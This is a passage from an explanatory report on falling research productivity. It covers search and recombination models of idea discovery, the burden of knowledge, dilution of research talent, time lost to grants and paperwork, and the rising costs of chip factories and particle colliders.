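The simplest explanation is depletion, meaning that researchers find the easier ideas first and leave the harder ones. Researchers may also need longer training than their predecessors or be less suited to the work on average. All of these effects would lower measured research productivity, and they can operate together, but only some would fade with time.

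### Research as a search for a new best

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum set out to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had both stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold. He modelled research as repeated sampling. Each attempt yields a production technique of random quality, and firms use only the best technique found so far, so an attempt adds nothing unless it beats the current best. Progress therefore gets harder as technology improves, even if the pool of possible techniques stays the same.

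If each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality, the chance that the next one sets a record after K draws is about 1/K. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) shows that this holds for practically any distribution. Similarly, in a stable climate, the chance that today is the hottest of K recorded days is 1/K. A laboratory that makes 100 draws a year can expect a record about every ten years once it has made 1,000 draws, but only about once a century after 10,000. To keep finding records at a constant rate, researchers have to increase their annual draws in proportion to the total already made, so research must grow exponentially. If each patent represents a record, patenting can stay constant while the number of researchers multiplies, as happened in Kortum's data.

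How much each record improves technology depends on how rare the best techniques are. If quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected best of K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore adds about 2.3 to the expected best.

A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, so extremely good techniques are less rare. The chance that a technique is better than x is x^(−β), where a higher β means a thinner tail. If β is 3, techniques twice as good are eight times as rare, however good the starting point.

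| Draws so far | Expected best, exponential distribution | Expected best, Pareto distribution with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 29.2 |

In the exponential column, the first tenfold increase in draws raises the best draw by 77 per cent, the second by 44 per cent and the third by 31 per cent. In the Pareto column, each tenfold increase raises it by about 115 per cent. The number of records is the same in both cases, but their size differs. On average, a new record beats the old one by 1 in the exponential case, however high the old one was, and by half the old one's value in the Pareto case.

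The idea production function follows from the Pareto case. The best technique, A, grows in proportion to K^(1/β), so K is proportional to A^β. If researchers make S draws a year, K grows at the rate S/K, and A grows at 1/β times that rate. Replacing K with A^β makes A's growth rate proportional to A^(−β) × S. This is the standard equation with λ = 1, so the diminishing-returns parameter β can be read as the thinness of the tail. With β at about 3, as in the American data, the total number of draws must rise eightfold for technology to double.

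An exponential distribution doesn't give a constant β. Even if the number of draws grows exponentially, the best technique improves by only a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. A distribution with an upper limit would slow growth even more. Kortum therefore concluded that steady productivity growth requires something like a Pareto tail. He also let past discoveries improve the distribution that later researchers draw from, but not by too much, because strong spillovers would have prevented the fall in patents per researcher that he wanted to explain.

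Jones shows that for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth, as in Romer's model, the logarithm of quality would have to follow a Pareto distribution, which would give quality an extraordinarily heavy tail. Jones offers this as an illustration, not a realistic possibility, because it implies far more inequality between large and small firms than exists.

Economists cannot observe the quality of untried techniques, so they infer the shape of the tail from the same growth figures it is supposed to explain. Kortum's model also predicts that patents per unit of research should fall, but Fort and colleagues find that American firms' patents per dollar of research have risen since 1977, while their research spending has roughly tripled. Either many patents no longer improve on the best existing technique, or researchers have more good material to draw on than the model allows.

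### Combining what is already known

New ideas often combine old ones, so each discovery may make others possible. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this observation in 1998. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) explains that he compared ideas to plants that breeders cross to create new varieties, which they can then cross again. One of his examples was Thomas Edison, who came up with a domestic lighting network by combining his electric lamp with the existing idea of distributing gas through pipes.

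The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, or about a million with 20 ingredients and about a trillion with 40. Most are worthless. In Weitzman's model, there are soon more possibilities than anyone can examine, so growth depends much more on people's capacity to process ideas than on the number of combinations.

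Jones added recombination to Kortum's search model. Suppose the quality of recipes follows the exponential distribution above. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, and the expected quality of the best one grows with the logarithm of that number, so it is roughly proportional to N. It is about 14 with 20 ingredients and about 28 with 40. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, the quality of the best recipe eventually grows by 2 per cent a year too, so exponential growth no longer requires a Pareto tail.

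The result still depends on the distribution, though less narrowly than Kortum's. With a normal distribution, the best recipe improves at half the rate at which the number of ingredients grows. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has such a thin tail that even combinatorial search produces only linear progress. A lognormal distribution has a heavier tail, so growth accelerates without limit.

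Even with recombination, growth in Jones's model requires a growing research workforce, as in other semi-endogenous models, because researchers have to add ingredients at an exponential rate. He also assumes that researchers who add an ingredient learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. Adding a forty-first ingredient would thus reveal about a trillion new results at once. If each recipe instead needed its own experiment, the number of recipes tested could grow only as fast as research effort, and a thin tail in the distribution of recipe quality would again lead to a slowdown. The model is most plausible where theory or experience lets researchers dismiss most combinations without trying them.

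In Kortum's version of the search model, the flow of valuable ideas is constant because each record is a large proportional improvement, while in Jones's it has to rise exponentially because each record is a small improvement on existing technology. Jones points out that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. This favours his recombination version, though the evidence depends on how well those counts measure the flow of valuable ideas.

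Drug research can be measured more directly because chemists can list the parts of a molecule. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergy compounds down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new compounds from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and 13 per cent introduced a new group. The share with new groups had declined over time. Among compounds that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew more citations from later patents and a stronger stock-market response.

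Teng's data suggest that depletion and recombination can happen together, with new ingredients becoming rarer while known ones can be combined in more ways. In his model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero. Those figures depend on his assumptions, including that the ingredients new to a firm are increasingly ones that another firm already knows. They are also based on one group of small molecules, many of which never became medicines.

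Patents from all fields show a similar shift. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the nineteenth century to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. But Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Lee Fleming in which inventions with new components or combinations were less useful on average, though their usefulness varied more. When only the best result counts, the extra variation can make up for the lower average.

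### The burden of knowledge

Real researchers, unlike those in the search model, have to learn what others have found before they can start looking for new ideas. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that this learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can respond by studying for more years, which leaves fewer for original work, or by mastering a narrower area, which makes them depend on collaborators.

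If he is right, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams. According to Fort and colleagues' summary of his evidence, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams as knowledge grows. He also found that inventors had become more specialised.

Longer study alone can explain only a small part of the decline in research productivity. Starting at 30 instead of 25 shortens an inventor's career that ends at 65 from 40 years to 35, a loss of one eighth. Narrower expertise could reduce productivity much more. If an invention that once took one person a year now takes four specialists a year, output per researcher has fallen by three quarters.

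A late start may reduce scientists' contributions by more than the number of lost years suggests if people do their best work when young. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer. But it might depend on years of experience rather than age, in which case a late start would only delay it.

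Each trend also has other possible causes. Teams may grow because equipment needs more operators, because distant colleagues can work together more easily, or because universities reward joint papers. Careers may start later because permanent jobs are scarce. Evidence on the composition of teams does little to settle the cause. Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026), in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, followed more than 100,000 economists from 1886 onward and found that the mix of junior and senior members on teams had stayed stable. If newcomers took ever longer to become useful, teams might rely more on senior members, but the mix could also stay the same if everyone started later.

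The burden of knowledge also does not have to grow with every discovery. A chip designer can ignore most of what engineers once knew about vacuum tubes, and a good theory can replace many separate facts. A better test would compare fields where old knowledge stays necessary with fields where a new approach has made much of it obsolete. If the burden matters, newcomers to fields where much of the old knowledge is obsolete should make their first discoveries at a younger age and in smaller teams.

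### Less suited researchers

Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers in the United States grew about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this expansion must have changed who does research. If the people best suited to research enter first, each later recruit lowers the average, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find.

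Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from pay because nobody measures it directly. They used a national survey of college graduates to follow people who changed jobs, and found that researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers have also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model of education and career choices to these patterns and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The expansion of college education alone would have lowered it slightly more, but the share of graduates who go into research declined, which raised average ability a little.

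Ekerdt and Wu object that dividing research spending by an average wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, does not correct for a fall in researchers' average ability. Suppose employers pay $10,000 for each unit of ability and the average researcher has ten units, so the average wage is $100,000. If the price per unit doubles and average ability halves, the average wage is still $100,000. Dividing spending by that wage then gives the right number of researchers but does not account for each contributing half as much as before. Measured research effort is therefore twice what it should be, and measured research productivity is half what it should be.

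Ability that halves over 57 years falls by about 1.2 per cent a year, close to the one-point wage correction that lowered Bloom and colleagues' β from about 3.1 to 2.5. The correction matters more in Ekerdt and Wu's own data, which start in 1960 and imply a smaller uncorrected β of 1.8. Applying it makes the steady growth rate in their model 1.85 times as high, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

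An updated abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* extends the period to 2021 and concludes that the true decline in research productivity is half the documented one. With roughly constant productivity growth, a sixfold rise in the number of researchers means a sixfold fall in growth per researcher. Dilution of average ability accounts for a factor of two, leaving a threefold fall that something else has to explain.

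Ekerdt and Wu call the fall in researchers' average ability transitional because it depends on researchers' share of the workforce. Once that share stops rising, average ability stops falling, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. Duplicated research, which λ measures, depends on the number of researchers and would continue. A forecaster who treats the whole past decline in research productivity as permanent will therefore predict too little growth.

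Some evidence for dilution does not depend on pay. In an appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two national samples of young Americans, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later sample had lower and more varied scores on a standard aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded enrolment in 2002.

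The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The survey that follows job changes began only in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades relies heavily on rising pay inequality, which may have other causes. The model also assumes that the spread of ability in the population stays fixed and that career choices reveal it. In 1960 discrimination kept many able women and members of minorities out of research. Their later entry would have raised average ability and offset part of the dilution.

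### Telling the causes apart

Each of these causes lowers growth per researcher, so economists cannot use that measure alone to distinguish them. But the causes would have different effects on other things economists can observe.

| Observation | Depletion | Burden of knowledge | Talent dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | no reason to change | rises | no reason to change |
| Team size and specialisation | no reason to change | both rise | no reason to change |
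| Output of equally able researchers with the same mastery of their field | falls | stays about the same | stays about the same |
| Researchers' share of the workforce stops rising | decline continues as technology advances | decline continues as knowledge accumulates | decline stops |

The third comparison would be the most useful but is hard to carry out. Ekerdt and Wu's appendix comes closest, with data on the patents that inventors received in the first ten years of their careers. After adjusting for patent year, inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap hardly shrinks when Ekerdt and Wu also adjust for the technology and the number of co-inventors, so larger teams do not seem to explain it. The gap is consistent with dilution, but they acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could account for part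 of it if a few years of experience now prepare an inventor less well than they used to.

Human limits probably contributed to the decline, given the evidence on age, teams and ability. Dilution probably explains no more than one halving of research productivity since 1960, and nobody has measured the burden of knowledge well enough to say how much it adds. Depletion is the most obvious explanation for the rest, but the case for it rests largely on ruling out other causes, and poorly organised research would produce the same unexplained gap.

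Depletion, if it is real, comes from nature, because the number of possible techniques and the rarity of good ones do not depend on who is looking. Even a researcher with perfect training and unlimited time would face the same odds. Talent dilution comes from how ability varies among people and how they choose careers, so better selection or wider access to education could reverse some of it.

The burden of knowledge comes partly from nature and partly from human limits. Nature determines how much someone must know to solve a problem, but learning it takes up so much of researchers' time because people die and their successors have to start from nothing. Longer working lives or faster teaching would reduce the share of time spent learning, and the burden would mostly disappear for a researcher whose knowledge could be copied, as an AI system's can. Recombination also depends on both, because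 nature sets the number of useful combinations, while in Weitzman's theory people's limited capacity to examine them holds growth back.

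## How much of the slowdown comes from the way science is funded and run?

Research productivity can fall even if ideas are as easy to find as ever, because measured research effort reflects how much a country spends on research, not how well it uses the money. If a scientist who used to spend all week in the laboratory now spends half of it filling in forms, her salary still counts in full and her measured productivity halves. Rewards that steer able scientists towards safe, minor projects would have a similar effect. Governments and universities could reverse these losses, but they could do nothing about the depletion of easily found ideas.

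Waste can explain a decline in research productivity only if the waste has grown. If researchers have always lost 40 per cent of their time, the system is inefficient, but that constant loss doesn't make productivity fall.

### Time lost to paperwork

The best-known figures on research time lost to grant requirements come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), through which American universities and federal agencies try to reduce grant paperwork. It surveys scientists who lead federally funded projects about how they divide their time on those projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the second survey, which 13,453 scientists at 111 institutions answered in early 2012. On average, they estimated that they spent 42 per cent of their research time meeting requirements: 15 per cent on writing proposals, 19 per cent on administration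 before and after the award, and 8 per cent on progress and final reports.

The first survey, in 2005, had produced almost the same total. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that the total had risen to 44.3 per cent by the third survey, in 2018.

All these figures are scientists' own estimates. Only 26 per cent of those invited in 2012 replied, and those who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer. Not all of the time is wasted, since writing a proposal can improve a research plan and ethics reviews protect patients. The scientists thought more administrative help would cut the 42 per cent to about 31, which would give them roughly a fifth more time for research.

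In explaining the slowdown, the growth in paperwork matters more than its level. Between 2005 and 2018, the share of scientists' time left for research fell from about 57.7 to 55.7 per cent, a loss of less than 4 per cent of their research time. At its long-run average rate of decline, American research productivity halves over the same 13-year span. Scientists may have lost much more time before 2005, when the surveys began. But even if they had done no paperwork in 1960, an increase to 44.3 per cent of their time by 2018 would have reduced productivity only 1.8-fold.

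Paperwork may have grown faster since the last survey. According to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), 62 per cent of the federal research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. But the number of rules is a poor guide to the time they take. One of the larger recent rules requires scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to plan how they will manage and share data. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research money expected the rule to cost them nearly $1.4 million a year, or less than 1.4 per cent of that money.

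### The cost of competing for grants

Scientists also spend time on applications that fail. Von Hippel and von Hippel (*To Apply or Not to Apply*, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists, who reported that an average proposal took its leader 116 hours and the other applicants 55. Schweiger (*Can't We Do Better?*, 2023) found that a proposal for energy research in Austria took about 50 working days. Since most proposals failed, applicants spent about 300 days for each one that won funding. These estimates are rough. Hill (*How long does it take to write a research grant application*) objects that people remember their use of time badly, and that the American project leaders had to guess their colleagues' hours.

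*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a British study, estimates the cost of the time spent applying for and reviewing grants. It surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two public research councils, although only 11 per cent responded. The average application cost £24,445 in their time, about 3 per cent of the sum requested. Only 23 per cent of applications succeeded, so there were more than four applications for every grant awarded, and their combined cost was about 13 per cent of the grant's value. An official estimate from 2006, which used a different method, was also 13 per cent, so there is no sign that the burden grew between the two studies.

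The burden is heavier where fewer applications succeed. The Scientist's *NIH continues to support the best science through R01s* gives a success rate of nearly 58 per cent for 1963, and NIH (2026) gives the recent rates. If an application to NIH costs 3 per cent of the sum requested, as in Britain, the rates imply these costs:

| Year | Applications that succeed | Cost of all applications, as a share of the grants awarded |
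|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 58% | 5% |
| 2023 | 21.3% | 14% |
| 2024 | 18.5% | 16% |
| 2025 | 13.0% | 23% |

Even if all of the extra cost since 1963 had come out of research, it would have reduced the amount of research by less than a fifth.

NIH grant success rates fell sharply in 2025, even though total spending rose slightly to $35.3 billion. Applications increased by 13 per cent, while NIH made a fifth fewer new and renewed awards. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* attributes the drop partly to a government policy that made NIH pay for several years of a grant at once, which left less money for other applicants. Some of the drop should be temporary, because grants paid in advance need no further money in later years, but in the meantime more scientists are writing proposals that fail.

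Funders could save much of this time by asking for shorter applications. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an Australian scheme that limited applications to 1,200 words. Applicants needed only about seven days to prepare one.

### Choosing projects by review or by lot

The case for competitive funding is weaker if reviewers can't pick the best projects. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* and found that reviewers' rankings predict a project's later citations weakly or not at all. Reviewers of the same proposal also tend to disagree. They may be able to separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but they have more trouble ranking the sound ones.

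If so, a funder loses little by drawing lots among the sound proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have both awarded some of their grants this way. The direct saving is small. In the British study, applicants bore 89 per cent of the cost of applying and panel members only 4 per cent, so replacing the panels with a lottery would save about half a per cent of the value of the grants. A lottery would raise productivity more if scientists, no longer having to impress a panel, proposed bolder projects. It also lets the funder compare winners with losers who differ only by chance, though any difference in their discoveries could take many years to appear.

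Reviewers seem to discourage bold projects. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council in which applicants with a record of high-risk research were less likely to win funding. They lost out mostly in the first round, when panels saw only a short summary and a CV.

### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, supports selected scientists for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are shorter, specify results in advance and are hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso used this difference in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) to estimate how funding affects discovery. They compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, weighted the two groups to make them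 more alike, and measured how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI investigators published high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects.

HHMI's patience may explain only part of the difference. According to MaRS's *Shortage of game-changing innovators and projects, or wrong incentives?*, the comparison scientists had smaller awards and had to supplement them with NIH grants, so the HHMI scientists had more money as well as more freedom. HHMI also chooses people it expects to use their freedom well, so the same terms might help an average scientist much less.

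Some also worry that scientists wait too long to run their own projects. The median age at a first major NIH grant is about 42, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). That age rose substantially in the 1990s and 2000s but has barely moved since 2021. A chart reproduced in Yirka's *NIH initiatives to overcome age bias in grant offerings appear to be working* (2017) shows that the median age among all holders of NIH's main project grant rose from 40 to 50 over several decades.

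The burden of knowledge could also explain why scientists win their first grants later. But knowledge has kept accumulating since 2021 while the age at first grant has stayed level, so the funder's choices probably matter too. NIH has tried to help younger applicants, and in 2023 it funded 30 per cent of early-career applicants and 32 per cent of established ones (NIH, 2026). The effect of later first grants on productivity is hard to estimate because scientists without a major grant usually still do research, though often on a senior colleague's problem.

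### Rewards for citations

In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, the economists Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) use incentives to argue directly against the view that ideas are harder to find. They describe a life cycle of scientific ideas. A new idea is usually crude, and many scientists have to try it out before anyone knows whether it is useful. This early work earns few citations because few others are working on the idea yet. Once the idea is known to be useful, a minor addition to it can earn many citations.

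Universities and funders have increasingly judged scientists by citations over the past fifty years. Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that this moved scientists from exploring new ideas to improving popular ones, until too few new ideas were ready to become breakthroughs. If so, scientists could find more good ideas if universities and funders rewarded exploration. Bhattacharya and Packalen propose scoring papers for novelty as well as impact, and show that the two scores are related but distinct.

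The theory fits the finding that large fields keep citing the same famous papers, though the number of papers alone could also explain this. The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* calls the theory interesting but notes that its main support is historical anecdotes. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, have since begun to model how rewards for citations may crowd researchers into established fields.

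Citation counts became important too late to have started the decline in papers' disruption scores or in American research productivity. Disruption scores fell most steeply before 1970, and research productivity had been falling since the 1930s.

### Fields after the death of a leading scientist

Established scientists may also hold a field back by discouraging newcomers with different ideas. This is hard to test because a leader may retire or move in response to the field's decline. An early death is much less likely to be a response to decline, so *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely.

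After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist, many of them from other fields, published 8.6 per cent more, according to the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. In the final version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) add that these newcomers drew on different earlier work and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

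The study shows that who controls a field can affect which ideas its researchers pursue. The effect is modest, though, and the 8.6 per cent increase in outsiders' papers must be weighed against the loss of the collaborators' work. Leading scientists have presumably always deterred rivals, so their influence could make productivity fall over time only if it grew stronger or lasted longer. The rising age of grant holders suggests that it may now last longer.

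### Could institutions explain a fall of several-fold?

Under generous assumptions, institutional problems at first seem large enough to explain the slowdown. If scientists did no paperwork in 1960 and now lose 44 per cent of their time to it, and if short grants, cautious reviewers and rewards for citations have halved what they discover in the remaining time, the two losses multiply to a 3.6-fold fall in productivity. That is more than the threefold decline since 1960 that remains after Ekerdt and Wu's correction for researchers' falling average ability.

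Both assumptions are extreme. Scientists in 1960 did some paperwork, and the halving is a guess. The HHMI study suggests that better funding terms can make a large difference to outstanding scientists, but it does not show that most scientists once had such terms and then lost them.

The estimate also applies only to scientists who depend on grants, and companies do most American research. If universities did a quarter of all research and their productivity fell 3.6-fold while companies' productivity stayed the same, overall productivity would fall by less than a fifth. The true effect could be larger, because companies build on university science.

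Chip makers and seed companies have also needed far more research for each percentage gain, even though they don't depend on NIH grants or promote engineers for their citations. Companies have bureaucracies too, and drug companies also face stricter regulation. But a chip maker that wasted much less than its rivals should have overtaken them. The rise in chip research also remained when Nintil excluded Intel and AMD.

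If Fort and colleagues are right that firms' patents per research dollar have risen since 1977, the evidence from companies is less one-sided. There would then be no decline in companies' patenting productivity for institutional problems to explain. The weakness would be in the part of growth that firms' own patents do not predict, and poorer public science could be one cause.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that institutions explain only part of the slowdown. Measured research productivity has fallen at firms in Germany and China as well, despite very different rules. The same practices may have spread across borders, since many countries now use competitive grants and citation counts, but they use them to different degrees. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study of 17 countries that compared changes in funding with changes in the number of highly cited papers. Countries with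 more competitive funding did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.3. That would account for about 9 per cent of the variation between countries, and the study could not show that competition was the cause.

The early decline in American research productivity is the hardest part of the slowdown to attribute to the way science is funded and run. Productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s. In 1963, NIH still funded more than half of its applicants, and most of today's research rules did not yet exist.

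Harder problems may cause some of the bureaucracy, because a project that needs more specialists and equipment also needs larger grants, more contracts and more supervision. Following HHMI investigators over several decades would help separate the two explanations, because they have escaped many of the usual constraints. If their major discoveries per person had fallen as fast as everyone else's, better funding terms would raise the level of productivity without stopping its decline.

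## Why have chip factories and particle colliders become so expensive?

Some fields now depend on equipment that only a few companies, or several governments together, can afford. A leading-edge chip factory costs $10–20 billion, according to the American law and economics think tank ICLE (2026). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wants to build a collider for about 15 billion Swiss francs, or $19 billion. Chip makers have to print ever smaller patterns, physicists need ever higher energies, and the known methods for both get more expensive at each step. But a high price alone doesn't show that research has become less productive.

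### What a chip factory costs

Gordon Moore, known for Moore's law, also stated a rule about costs, which he credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law*, 2025). At that rate, the cost would have risen about 1,700-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Chip factory costs have lately risen more slowly than Rock's law implies. If they had doubled every four years to reach $20 billion in 2025, they would have been about $110 million in 1995. Leading-edge factories already cost around $1 billion by then, and the cost has since doubled every seven to nine years.

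Much of the cost comes from lithography, the step in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is hard to reduce below about 0.3. At that value, the older machines, which use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres in one pass. Chip makers printed smaller features by using several passes per layer, but each pass adds cost. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33. The newest "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55, which lowers it to about 7 nanometres.

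EUV light is hard to make and control. EUV machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The only maker of these machines is the Dutch company ASML, whose *Annual Report 2025* notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter in work of this accuracy.

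The report's figures also give a rough price for High-NA machines. ASML sold four in 2025, up from two in 2024, and its revenue from them rose by about €0.7 billion, or €350 million for each extra machine. This fits ICLE's figure of more than $400 million. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts all EUV sales in 2025 at €11.6 billion. Subtracting High-NA revenue leaves about €230 million for each of the 44 standard machines. A High-NA machine therefore costs about 50 per cent more than a standard one and can print features 40 per cent smaller.

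### Fewer companies at the frontier

Expensive factories favour large producers. A company that writes off a $20 billion factory over five years is charged $4 billion a year, however many chips it sells. If the factory runs full and makes 400,000 wafers a year, the cost is $10,000 a wafer, but for a rival that can fill only half of an identical factory, it is $20,000.

About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. Most have since dropped out, including GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's factories and stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* compares the plans of TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus, the four manufacturers still competing to make advanced processors. It warns that rising costs could force out Samsung or Intel. TSMC already dominates 3-nanometre production, according to the research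 firm TrendForce, quoted in Lapedus' *Foundryecosystem Report*.

With fewer competitors, companies may duplicate less of each other's research, but they may also try fewer approaches, so research productivity could rise or fall.

### Factory cost, cost per transistor and research productivity

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors, and transistors can become cheaper while research productivity falls. If factory costs had followed Rock's law from 1971 to 2014, they would have risen 1,700-fold, while the number of transistors on each chip rose three-million-fold. If each factory had also kept making the same number of chips, factory cost per transistor would have fallen about 1,700-fold. Research productivity fell 18-fold over the same years, by Bloom and colleagues' main estimate.

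Bajarin (2026) argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per transistor, after staying nearly flat for years, is now rising with TSMC's N2 and A16 processes because the cost of a wafer has risen faster than the number of transistors on it. This is a rise in manufacturing cost, which can happen even if denser designs are as easy to find as before. It may still affect research later, because customers have less reason to pay for a denser chip if its transistors are no cheaper.

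Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort for chips probably excludes factory costs. It covers only research budgets, and companies normally record a factory that makes chips for sale as capital investment. ASML, for example, reports €4.7 billion of research costs in 2025 separately from the €1.6 billion it spent on property, plant and equipment. The measure does include laboratory equipment and materials, because research budgets pay for them. The cost of developing an EUV machine is therefore part of the equipment maker's research budget, but the price a chip maker pays for one to use in production is normally recorded as capital investment.

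The 18-fold increase in research effort is based on research budgets, which leave out spending on factories. TSMC typically puts 30–50 per cent of its revenue into capital investment, and 40–60 per cent or more into investment and research together, according to Conversable Economist. Research is therefore only about a tenth of revenue, and including factories would make the total several times larger. Including them would make the rise in effort steeper only if spending on factories had grown faster than spending on research. Because the 18-fold figure excludes factories, their rising cost cannot explain it.

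When economists measure an industry's progress by total factor productivity (TFP), they count factories as an input. A chip maker that needs more machinery to produce the same output therefore has lower TFP, even if its research is going well.

### Larger rings for higher energies

A collider's only purpose is research, so its entire cost is a research cost. Physicists use colliders to smash particles together and create heavier ones, and heavier particles take more energy to create. This energy is measured in teraelectronvolts (TeV). One TeV is the energy an electron gains by accelerating through a trillion volts.

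CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC) would be two machines, built one after the other in the same tunnel. The first, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, and the second, FCC-hh, would collide protons. CERN followed the same sequence when it built its current machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in the tunnel that had housed the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP). The FCC energies and dates in the table come from Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation.

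| Machine | Ring | Highest collision energy | Timetable | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEP (electrons and positrons) | 27 km | 0.21 TeV | tunnelling from 1983, running from 1989 | 1.3 billion francs |
| LHC (protons) | 27 km | 13.6 TeV | approved in 1994, opened in 2008 | 5 billion francs, reusing LEP's tunnel |
| FCC-ee (electrons and positrons) | 91 km | 0.365 TeV | decision due in 2028, running from about 2045 | 15 billion francs |
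| FCC-hh (protons) | 91 km | 100 TeV | after 2070 | not part of the 15 billion |

Magnets bend the particles' path to keep them inside the ring. The faster particles go, the harder they are to bend, and for protons this gives a simple rule:

beam energy in TeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in teslas × bending radius in kilometres

The LHC's magnets bend protons along curves with a radius of 2.8 kilometres. At 8.1 teslas, each beam reaches 0.3 × 8.1 × 2.8, or 6.8 TeV, so two beams colliding head-on give 13.6 TeV. Higher energies require a stronger field, a larger radius or both. The proposed FCC-hh would need about 7.4 times the LHC's energy in a ring 3.4 times as long, so its magnets would have to be a little over twice as strong, at about 17 teslas. The superconducting wire in the LHC's main magnets cannot carry enough current at such fields, and the alternatives are more expensive and more brittle.

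Electrons pose a different problem because they radiate far more energy than heavier particles do when their path bends. The loss per lap is proportional to the fourth power of the energy and inversely proportional to the bending radius. At its highest energy, an electron in LEP lost about 3 per cent of its energy on every lap. FCC-ee would run at 1.75 times that energy, so the loss would be more than nine times as large in LEP's tunnel, but less than three times as large in a ring 3.4 times as long. The machine has to replace this energy continuously, which helps explain its demand for electricity. The FCC could need as much as a city of 700,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*.

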